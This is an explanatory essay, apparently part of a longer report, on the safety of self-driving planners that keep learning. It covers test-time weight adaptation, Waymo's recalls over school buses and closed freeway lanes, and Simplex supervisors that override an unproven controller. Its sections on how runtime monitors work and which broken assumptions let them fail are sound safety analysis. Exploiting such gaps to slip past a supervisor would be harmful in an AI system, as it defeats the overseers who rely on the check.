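With either method, the car drives with untested weights that depend on its recent sensor input. A company could run the update procedure on thousands of recorded drives before release. That would be useful evidence, but it would cover only a sample of the weights that can arise on the road.

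Changing few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. In the ContinualDrive experiments, training adapters with under 1% of Diffusion Planner's weights did more damage than training all of them. P²-TTA's clipping doesn't guarantee a small total change either, because the running average moves with the weights. With the published settings, the average can move by 0.001 per update, so 1,000 accepted updates in the same direction could shift a value by about 1. That would be drastic for normalisation scales, which usually start training at 1. This is a worst case, and Fang and colleagues stayed well below it by restoring the original weights after each recorded scene.

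If two cars run the same release but one has driven through fog and the other through sunshine, they could receive identical images at the same junction and choose different trajectories. Investigators of a crash would need the exact weights at that moment, or a log complete enough to reconstruct them. Regular resets would return the cars to the tested checkpoint, but the company would still have to show that every set of weights a car can reach between resets is safe.

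Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the scene, and that their acceptance check doesn't evaluate collision safety directly. Lowering the entropy can't give a planner a safe distance it never learned. If the planner that learned to merge 15 metres behind a motorcycle is confident in that merge, the entropy is already low and Centaur has little to correct. A merge at 15 metres and one at 30 could even fall into the same cluster, since both go slightly to one side.

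### Changing the candidates instead of the weights

Some of the benefit may be available without changing the weights. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights and scoring procedure of trained planners fixed and changes only the set of candidate trajectories.

The main test of Expand-and-Prune used LAD-Drive, a planner that normally refines 20 rough trajectories in two stages. Expand-and-Prune adds 30 more, distributed across six manoeuvres, such as a left turn or a lane change, according to the probability the planner assigns to each. It also carries over between one and five of the best trajectories from the previous frame, corrected for the car's movement. After the first stage, it keeps between 4 and 12 candidates, with more when the scores are uncertain, whereas Centaur tries to reduce the uncertainty through training.

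In closed-loop simulation on the LangAuto benchmark, the driving score rose from 68.2 to 75.9. Route completion and the score for avoiding infractions both improved. The whole system's time per decision rose from 45.0 to 47.2 milliseconds. Schmidt and colleagues chose the settings by comparing many variants on the same benchmark, so 75.9 is probably somewhat too high. With another planner, BridgeDrive, they used only the carried-over trajectories and the pruning, and the combined score on unfamiliar scenarios rose from 76.4 to 80.5.

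A company would still have to validate the planner again with Expand-and-Prune in place, because 72.5% of the trajectories finally selected in LAD-Drive came from the added candidates. But it could do that once, before release. Every car would keep the same weights, and engineers could replay a decision from the sensor data, the few carried-over trajectories and the random seed for the added ones.

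### Learning from selected takeovers

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learning but changes its source. In its method, SAGE, an expert takes over in dangerous or unfamiliar situations, and the driving policy learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a rule-based controller or another trained policy.

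A group of predictive networks estimates what will happen over the next few moments. SAGE combines the predicted probability of a safety violation, c, with the networks' uncertainty, σ, into a risk signal that the researchers call fear:

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The expert takes over when F exceeds a threshold. That threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, which the researchers call curiosity. Suppose c is 0.3, σ is 0.5 and β is 0.5, so F is 0.4. On a familiar road with a threshold of 0.6 the policy keeps driving, and on a strange one with a threshold of 0.35 the expert takes over. (These figures are invented.)

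Once the expert takes control, it keeps it for a short period so that control doesn't switch back and forth. The policy then imitates the expert's actions, most strongly where SAGE estimates that they were better than the policy's own. During training, a penalty grows whenever average fear exceeds a set limit, and any violation counts as a large loss that later progress can't offset.

In simulated traffic built from Waymo recordings, with other vehicles made deliberately aggressive, the SAGE policy crashed in 13.2% of test scenarios, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement-learning policy. Only SAGE had help from an expert during training, which explains part of the gap.

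The field tests used a small ground robot indoors, at about 0.4 metres per second. SAGE reached the goal in all 20 trials of each of four scenarios. A conventional planner also succeeded in all 20 trials in each of the two scenarios with fixed obstacles, but in only 8 and 10 in the two with moving ones. HG-DAgger, which also learns from expert corrections, succeeded in between 16 and 20 trials per scenario. SAGE's 80 successes in 80 trials are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate of almost 4%, and tests on a slow indoor robot are weak evidence of how a car would perform on a motorway.

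In one scenario the robot went through nine rounds of driving and fine-tuning. At first it relied on an expert, which stopped abruptly for a crossing vehicle. By the end it steered behind the vehicle. A company working in such rounds could test each new policy before using it, which Centaur and P²-TTA don't allow. The takeover rule is harder to validate because it depends on learned networks to estimate the danger. Hu and colleagues warn that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors degrade or a scenario is highly unusual, and they don't claim that SAGE guarantees absolute safety.

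## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026, and hazards that remained after a software change

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo issued at least five recalls of the driving software in its robotaxis. These recalls show how a hazard is discovered while the cars are carrying passengers on public roads, and how hard it is to confirm that an update has removed it. In a software recall like this, Waymo reports a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, and installs new software on the cars it owns without having to bring them back to a workshop.

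None of the filings or news reports attributes these failures to continued learning. The school-bus problem began with a software release, but Waymo did not specify in its filing whether that release involved a retrained network, rewritten code or both.

### How a change in prediction affected stops for school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, drove across the front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and passed the stop arm on the other side. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

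Waymo explained the cause of a related problem on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 recalled vehicles. The driving software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

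The features for priority vehicles predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The fault came from combining them with the new predictions, so engineers who tested the new prediction method on its own might have found nothing wrong. This seems closest to an evidence gap, where a release changes a behaviour that an earlier version got right. It wasn't an unspecified hazard in the strict sense, because the duty to wait for a school bus was well known.

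Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix before the next regular release, and it installed the fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The faulty behaviour therefore remained on the road for about eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

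### Violations after the update

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it fixed the problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). In the NHTSA email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had complied. By then the district had documented 19 violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about its software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because the rollout lasted until 17 November.

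That explanation doesn't account for later cases. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that the district issued a 20th citation after Waymo had declared the problem fixed. Atlanta's schools had counted six cases by then. In its filing, Waymo connects only 12 citations to the August release, so some of the other cases may have had a different cause.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a later violation. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, during the hours when the district had wanted Waymo's cars off the road. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises driverless cars from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan,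 wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause yet. But on these facts, the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended and the car would still have passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query began on Friday 6 November, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), and NHTSA announced it the following Monday. NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after the date Waymo reported the remedy complete. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*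 (2026).

### What the counts can establish

The fix may have lowered the rate of violations despite the regulator's statement, because the periods before and after it have very different lengths. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 20 violations in those two months and 30 in the following nine months of school. Most violations would then have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two thirds. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. The hazard would still remain at a lower rate, and NHTSA has good reason to ask what caused the remaining cases.

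A period without violations is also weak evidence at first. If violations occur independently at a steady rate of r per week, the probability of seeing none in t weeks is

e^(−rt)

The Las Vegas Review-Journal put Austin's rate at about 1.5 violations per week in November 2025. At that rate, two weeks would pass without a violation only about 5% of the time, so two such weeks would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. But if a fix removed 90% of the violations, the rate would be 0.15 per week, and it would take 20 weeks without a violation to rule out that lower rate with the same confidence. This is more than half a school year, and Waymo would probably release more software versions in the meantime, each of which could change the behaviour again.

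Waymo's statement about citations therefore deserves some weight. March to early November contains roughly 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. But somebody has to notice a violation and issue a citation, so some violations could have gone uncited. A better measure would divide the violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in its information request.

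### Freeway construction zones and competing hazards

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began driving into closed parts of freeways, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

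CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a passenger's account of a May incident. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

Waymo gave two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise the construction zone, end up "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Waymo did not name those hazards, but they might include having to brake hard in front of fast traffic where a lane ends, or squeeze into a small gap beside a lorry, while the lane behind the cones may be empty.

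A planner might give the small gap a penalty of 8 and the closed lane a penalty of 5, and so choose the closed lane. (The penalties are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its software ranks these hazards.) This reduces the risk of hitting the lorry, but it puts the car at speed among workers and machinery that may be hidden from its sensors. Raising the penalty for closed lanes to 10 would correct this choice, but elsewhere it could make the car brake or squeeze into a gap to avoid an open lane with a few stray cones in it.

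The school-bus fault involved a similar conflict: the software gave a sensible aim, keeping out of the bus's way, priority over remaining stopped for children. In both cases, Waymo's remedy changed the order of priority. According to the amended NHTSA filing of 2 July, the freeway update also improved the recognition of construction zones and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo added ways to identify planned closures beforehand and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

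### Closed lanes again in autumn

The entries continued after the update. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, summarises Waymo's later filing and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

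California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

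Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets and filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes and, according to AutoSpies, is numbered 26E086 and covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. The June recall covered only the fifth generation. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November. The company said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries.

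If the list of incidents is complete, no Waymo car entered a closed lane for three months after the June update, until the first cases in October. Waymo could reasonably have taken that as a sign that the update had worked. The reports don't establish what changed. The June fix may never have covered every kind of closure, the cars may have met more difficult closures in autumn, or a later release may have undone part of the fix.

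### Restricting where the cars drive

In several of these cases, Waymo limited where or when its cars could drive before it had a software remedy. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reported that Waymo kept its cars off freeways during the June recall while it developed the fix. For a recall in May, Waymo updated its maps and set tighter limits on driving in bad weather as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). That recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car slowed for a flooded road but didn't stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

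| Recall | Vehicles | First measure | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software fix | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and new maps | In development at the time of the recall |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway restriction | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway pause | In development on 20 November |
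| Traffic direction by hand, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software fix | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

An operational restriction makes the operational design domain smaller. Its advantage is that engineers don't have to know why the car misbehaves. If no car drives on a freeway, no car enters a closed freeway lane, and the company can use location data to check the same day that its cars are staying off freeways. The restriction also reduces the service the company can offer, which gives it a reason to lift the restriction as soon as it believes the fix works.

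A narrower restriction disrupts service less but needs better information. Keeping cars away from planned construction works only if the plans reach the company and the road crews follow them, and a weather limit depends on knowing where the rain will collect. The school-hours restriction in Austin would have been simple to enforce, but it would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day.

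### Waymo's overall safety claims

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo claims that it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* repeats these figures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

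In December 2025 Waymo also said it believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers set a low standard here. In the January incident in Austin, for example, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

I think a good crash record is compatible with these recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane entries, so its crash statistics would not reveal either problem. A trip counts as safe in those figures even if the car speeds through an empty construction zone or passes a school bus's stop arm just before a child steps out. Crash rates are good evidence about average risk, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular fix worked.

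### Would a supervisor have kept the cars out?

None of the filings discusses a supervisor of the kind described earlier, so the answers here are inferences from Waymo's descriptions of the failures.

A supervisor that only prevented collisions would probably have let a car enter an empty closed lane. Such a supervisor checks whether the baseline controller could still stop the car before it hits anything, and in an empty lane it could. The supervisor might even have accepted the closed lane while rejecting a small gap beside a lorry, because the empty lane leaves more room.

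The supervisor could still have helped further into the zone. With the braking figures from the motorcycle example, a car at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs about 57 metres to stop. If its sensors detected a parked lorry 100 metres ahead, the supervisor would have time to brake. If a worker stepped out from behind the lorry when the car was 20 metres away, the car could stop in time only if it was travelling at about 49 km/h or less. The supervisor would slow the car that much beforehand only if its rules accounted for people hidden beside the road. Engineers who wrote the rules for freeways might have assumed that nobody walks there.

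Engineers could add a rule to the supervisor against entering closed lanes. Of Waymo's two causes, the rule would have helped only with the first, where the software recognised the closure but gave it too little weight, because it could not take effect if the software failed to recognise the closure. The supervisor would also need a safe alternative, and stopping in a freeway lane in front of fast traffic may be more dangerous than driving through the cones. Engineers would have to decide between these hazards when they designed the supervisor.

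A rule for school buses is easier to write, because the car has already stopped and can usually stay stopped. Waymo's account implies that in the autumn cases the software had recognised the bus and was yielding to it. A supervisor that kept the car stationary until the bus retracted its stop arm would therefore have blocked the fault in the August release, even if nobody had foreseen the effect of the new predictions. In the January case the software needed help to decide whether the bus's signals were active. A supervisor that treated every doubtful case as a school bus with active signals, and ignored the remote agent's answer, would have prevented that violation. But it would also leave robotaxis waiting behind empty parked buses, and a remote agent could not send them on.

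## The Simplex architecture and the proof that a black-box controller can be kept safe

Collisions with fixed obstacles are simpler for a supervisor to handle than closed lanes or school buses, because engineers can state the rule in distances and speeds. They can then prove that, under certain assumptions, the supervisor will prevent such collisions whatever the planner commands. Such supervisors usually use the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s for industrial control and radar systems.

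### Upgrading software while a plant is running

Simplex was created to address companies' reluctance to change software that works. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory whose research department had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The factory never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production completely.

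Backup computers don't solve this problem. Suppose three computers run a plant and vote on every command. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They solve it by letting the controllers behave differently, provided that each one meets the same safety requirements. For example, an aircraft's oxygen masks and its pressurised cabin work differently, but both keep the passengers alive.

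*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes how to upgrade a control system while it keeps running, and demonstrates the method on a deposition process used in chip manufacturing. A company faces much the same problem when it introduces a newly retrained planner.

### Recoverable states

Simplex has three components:

- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. In an automated car, this is the planner.
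- The baseline controller is the fallback, and engineers can prove what it will do.
- The decision module is the supervisor. Once in every control period, which might last a tenth of a second, it applies a switching rule to choose between the other two.

The supervisor has to switch to the baseline controller while the car is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which that controller can keep it safe from then on. A rule that only forbids collisions could switch too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it.

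The set of recoverable states depends on the baseline controller as well as the vehicle. A fallback that can steer around an obstacle could recover from some states in which a fallback that only brakes would crash. Engineers therefore have to design the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

### The proof by induction

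The supervisor accepts a command only if every state that the command can lead to within one control period is recoverable. Otherwise it hands control to the baseline controller. The proof that this keeps the car safe has four steps:

1. The car starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose the car is in a recoverable state at some later check, and the supervisor accepts the planner's command. The car then stays in recoverable states until the next check, because the supervisor would otherwise have rejected the command.
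3. Suppose the supervisor rejects the command instead. The baseline controller takes over from a recoverable state and can keep the car safe indefinitely, so every state it brings the car to is recoverable as well.
4. In both cases the car is in a recoverable state at the next check. The same argument applies to the check after that, and so on for the whole drive. No recoverable state is unsafe, so the car never reaches an unsafe one.

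A slightly more permissive rule also works. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, write x for the current state, u for the proposed command, U for the set of unsafe states and R for the set of recoverable ones. Their supervisor has to reject u if either of these conditions fails:

- no state in U is reachable from x under u during the control period
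- every state reachable from x under u at the end of the period is in R

The car only has to be recoverable at the end of the period, because the supervisor can't switch controllers before then.

A neural planner computes its command as u = π(x, θ), where θ stands for its weights. The proof applies to every possible u and doesn't depend on π or θ, so it remains valid if retraining changes θ. It would also cover a planner that Centaur updates between frames, or one that produces random numbers. Engineers therefore don't have to repeat the verification when they change the primary controller, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the practical advantages of such supervisors.

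The unproven controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, without needing any information about why the pilot had stopped flying. Hobbs and colleagues class this system as a Simplex design.

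Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless warn that a supervisor should add to engineers' confidence in the primary controller and can't replace that confidence. One reason is that the proof holds only if all its assumptions are true.

### What the proof assumes

Some of the assumptions appear in the theorem itself, and others are implicit in its definitions:

- **Starting state.** The car is in a recoverable state when the supervisor begins work.
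- **Unsafe states.** The set U contains everything that the engineers want to prevent. A set that contains only collisions would leave out closed lanes, for example.
- **Baseline controller.** The fallback really can keep the car safe from every state that the supervisor treats as recoverable. Engineers can rarely calculate the exact set, so they use a smaller one that they can prove lies inside it.
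- **Vehicle model.** The car's actual motion stays within the range that the supervisor predicts, despite wet roads, slopes, worn tyres and the delay before the brakes act.
- **Surroundings.** Obstacles behave as the model says. A wall stays where it is, but for moving traffic engineers must also assume limits on how other people drive.
- **Measurements.** The supervisor knows the car's state, or at least how wrong its estimate can be. Faulty sensing can break this assumption, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses it by applying the architecture to perception.
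- **Timing.** Every check finishes before its deadline, and the baseline controller can take over immediately.
- **Implementation.** The supervisor's software and hardware carry out the rule correctly, and the planner can affect the car only through the commands that the supervisor checks.

Learning can still undermine the guarantee through the last few of these. If a company uses one network both to plan and to measure the distance to obstacles for the supervisor, retraining that network changes the supervisor's measurements, and the guarantee then depends on the weights θ. The same would happen during the drive if the supervisor took its distances from perception that P²-TTA adapts.

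### A car approaching a wall

For example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It can brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the supervisor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The baseline controller brakes at the full 6 m/s².

The worst command is full acceleration. If the supervisor accepts it, the car has to survive 0.1 seconds of acceleration and then brake to a standstill. With v for the speed, t for the control period, a for the acceleration and b for the braking, the distance d to the wall must satisfy

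d ≥ vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

During the 0.1 seconds, the car travels 1.5 + 0.015 = 1.515 metres and reaches 15.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 15.3² / 12 = 19.51 metres. The supervisor can therefore accept the command only if the wall is at least about 21.0 metres away.

A cautious supervisor could apply this limit to every command. A supervisor that accounts for the actual command can be more permissive, because holding a steady speed requires only 20.25 metres and full braking only 18.75.

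Suppose the wall is 21.5 metres away and a newly retrained planner commands full acceleration. The supervisor accepts the command. A tenth of a second later, the car is 19.985 metres from the wall at 15.3 m/s, and the planner commands full acceleration again. If the supervisor accepted this command, the car would need 21.8 metres to stop, so the supervisor rejects it and the baseline controller brakes. The car stops 48 centimetres from the wall. To keep control at the second check, the planner would have had to command braking of at least about 4.1 m/s².

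The margin of 48 centimetres depends on the assumptions about braking. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 31 km/h. If the road is dry but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, it hits the wall at about 20 km/h. In both cases the supervisor applies its rule correctly, but the vehicle model is wrong.

For more complicated systems, engineers need a systematic way to find the switching rule. Damare and colleagues derive it from a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero while the baseline controller is in charge. For the car, a suitable function is

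h = d − v²/12

which is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully from this moment. Full braking leaves h unchanged, and any other command reduces it while the car is moving.

At each check the supervisor predicts h one period ahead. In its simplest version, the rule is to switch to the baseline controller if

h + t·h′ − λ ≤ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h changes under the proposed command and λ is the largest possible error of this straight-line prediction. At 15 m/s and 21.0225 metres from the wall, h is 2.2725. Full acceleration reduces it by 22.5 metres per second, which is 2.25 over the period, and λ is 0.0225. The result is exactly zero, so the method gives the same limit of about 21.0 metres. The supervisor must also switch if the car could leave the range of speeds and positions for which λ is valid. Damare and colleagues applied the method to small electricity grids,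 where a neural network controls the voltage and no simple formula for stopping distance is available.

### Checking the fallback while the system runs

Proving that a baseline controller is safe can be hard, especially if it does more than brake. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their supervisor always keeps a complete backup plan in memory, such as "steer to the side of the road and stop". In every control period, it does the following:

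1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and is meant to end somewhere safe.
3. The supervisor simulates the plan. If the system would remain safe throughout, and for ever after the plan ends, the new plan replaces the stored one. Otherwise the supervisor keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the next command of whichever plan is now in memory.

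In the wall example, the first plan is to accelerate for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a standstill. In simulation the car stops 48 centimetres from the wall, so the supervisor stores the plan. The next plan, which begins with another 0.1 seconds of acceleration, would end in a collision. The supervisor discards it, and the car follows the stored plan and brakes.

The proof is again by induction, this time on the stored plan. The initial plan is assumed to be safe. The supervisor replaces it only with another safe plan, and carrying out one command of a safe plan leaves a remainder that is still safe. The baseline controller doesn't have to be reliable, because the supervisor carries out its plans only after checking them. If the baseline controller fails to produce a plan, or the check takes too long, the system follows the stored one.

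The fallback can now be a neural network too, so a company could retrain both the planner and the fallback without a new proof for either. It would still have to trust the supervisor, the vehicle model and the initial plan. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model, but argue that traditional control theory needs one as well.

A supervisor could keep the car safe by rejecting every new plan and leaving it parked, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It states that the advanced controller stays in control the whole time if it only gives commands from which a safe plan exists, if the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and if the supervisor accepts every safe plan. A poor baseline controller therefore reduces performance without making the system less safe.

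The architecture was tested on simulated F-16s that started on a circle and flew straight towards the opposite side. The fallback consisted of collision-avoidance neural networks based on a system for two aircraft. The supervisor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
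| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were already safe but made the aircraft take long detours. The supervisor let the aircraft fly much straighter and closer together. With 15 aircraft, the closest pair cleared the limit by half a foot. That margin is enough in a simulation where the supervisor's model is exactly right, but real aircraft would need a larger one to allow for position errors and wind.

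Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. The system made a decision every two seconds, so if the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead each time. If a check ran out of time, the aircraft would still be safe, but they would fall back on their stored plan, which at the start was to circle indefinitely. The checks were much faster for a group of seven simple robots, taking only about 1.5 milliseconds even when the supervisor allowed for errors in the robots' positions and speeds.

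### Retraining while the baseline controller drives

After a dangerous command, the supervisor in the original Simplex disabled the advanced controller until somebody switched it back on. This precaution makes sense in a factory, but it would leave a car on its fallback controller after the advanced controller's first mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the interruption to correct the mistake.

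While the baseline controller is in control, the neural controller keeps proposing commands, but the system doesn't carry them out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done. Commands that the supervisor would have rejected receive a large penalty, and the others receive a reward based on how well they perform. The system updates the neural controller's weights after every step. It later returns control to the neural controller, and Phan and colleagues call this return reverse switching.

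They offer two rules for when to hand control back to the neural controller. The supervisor can simulate that controller for several steps and check that no intervention would be needed, or it can wait until the system is far enough from the boundary of the recoverable states. Their simulated rover, a small wheeled robot, used the second rule. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the baseline controller took over if an obstacle would come closer than 0.41 metres. It handed control back only when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents constant switching.

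The timing of the return doesn't affect safety, because the supervisor keeps checking every command. If it hands control back too early and the network repeats its mistake, the supervisor rejects the command again. The system therefore remains safe even if the retraining fails.

Training the network on its own rejected commands matters. Phan and colleagues used two learning algorithms to train networks to balance a pole. In one version, the system replaced each dangerous command with the baseline controller's command and trained the network on the replacement. When tested without the supervisor, these networks gave a dangerous command in all 1,000 runs. Networks that had trained on the dangerous commands, with a penalty, gave none in 1,000 runs. A company that retrains its planner on driving logs could have the same problem if the logs leave out the commands that the supervisor rejected.

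For the rover, Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 drives around 12 fixed obstacles. The baseline controller had to take over in 456 of them, which led to about 71,000 updates. They then tested the network alone, without a supervisor, from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

| Updates | Gave a dangerous command | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
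| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates improved the network more than another three million steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations in which the rover had got into trouble. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results are little evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar surroundings. Eight dangerous commands in 1,000 drives would also be far too many without a supervisor.

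The other main experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't remove insulin from the body, so the baseline controller turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the neural controller. It brought the patient into an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The amount of retraining is unclear, because they report 61 updates but the baseline controller took over in 250 runs, and each takeover should have led to at least one update.

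The pancreas example also shows that the guarantee covers only the states defined as unsafe. Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the supervisor treats only values below 4 as unsafe. If the pump stays off, blood sugar can rise above 11 without violating the guarantee.

These are early results from simulations, and the method might work more slowly in a car. The rover's baseline controller was in charge for an average of 156 steps per takeover, but an emergency stop from 15.3 m/s takes only about 2.6 seconds, or 25 control periods, so the car would need about 2,800 such stops to collect 71,000 updates, unless it also trained while standing still. Each retrained planner would drive differently in ways that the penalty doesn't cover, and the proof guarantees nothing about comfort, progress or traffic rules.

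### The cost of caution

Every margin in the proof makes the supervisor intervene earlier. If it checked the car only every 0.5 seconds, the planner would need 30.6 metres to the wall instead of 21.0. An unnecessary emergency stop annoys the passengers and could cause a rear-end collision.

To design the F-16's automatic recovery system, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from these tests that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot said pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false recovery, and that the developers ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions in their requirements.

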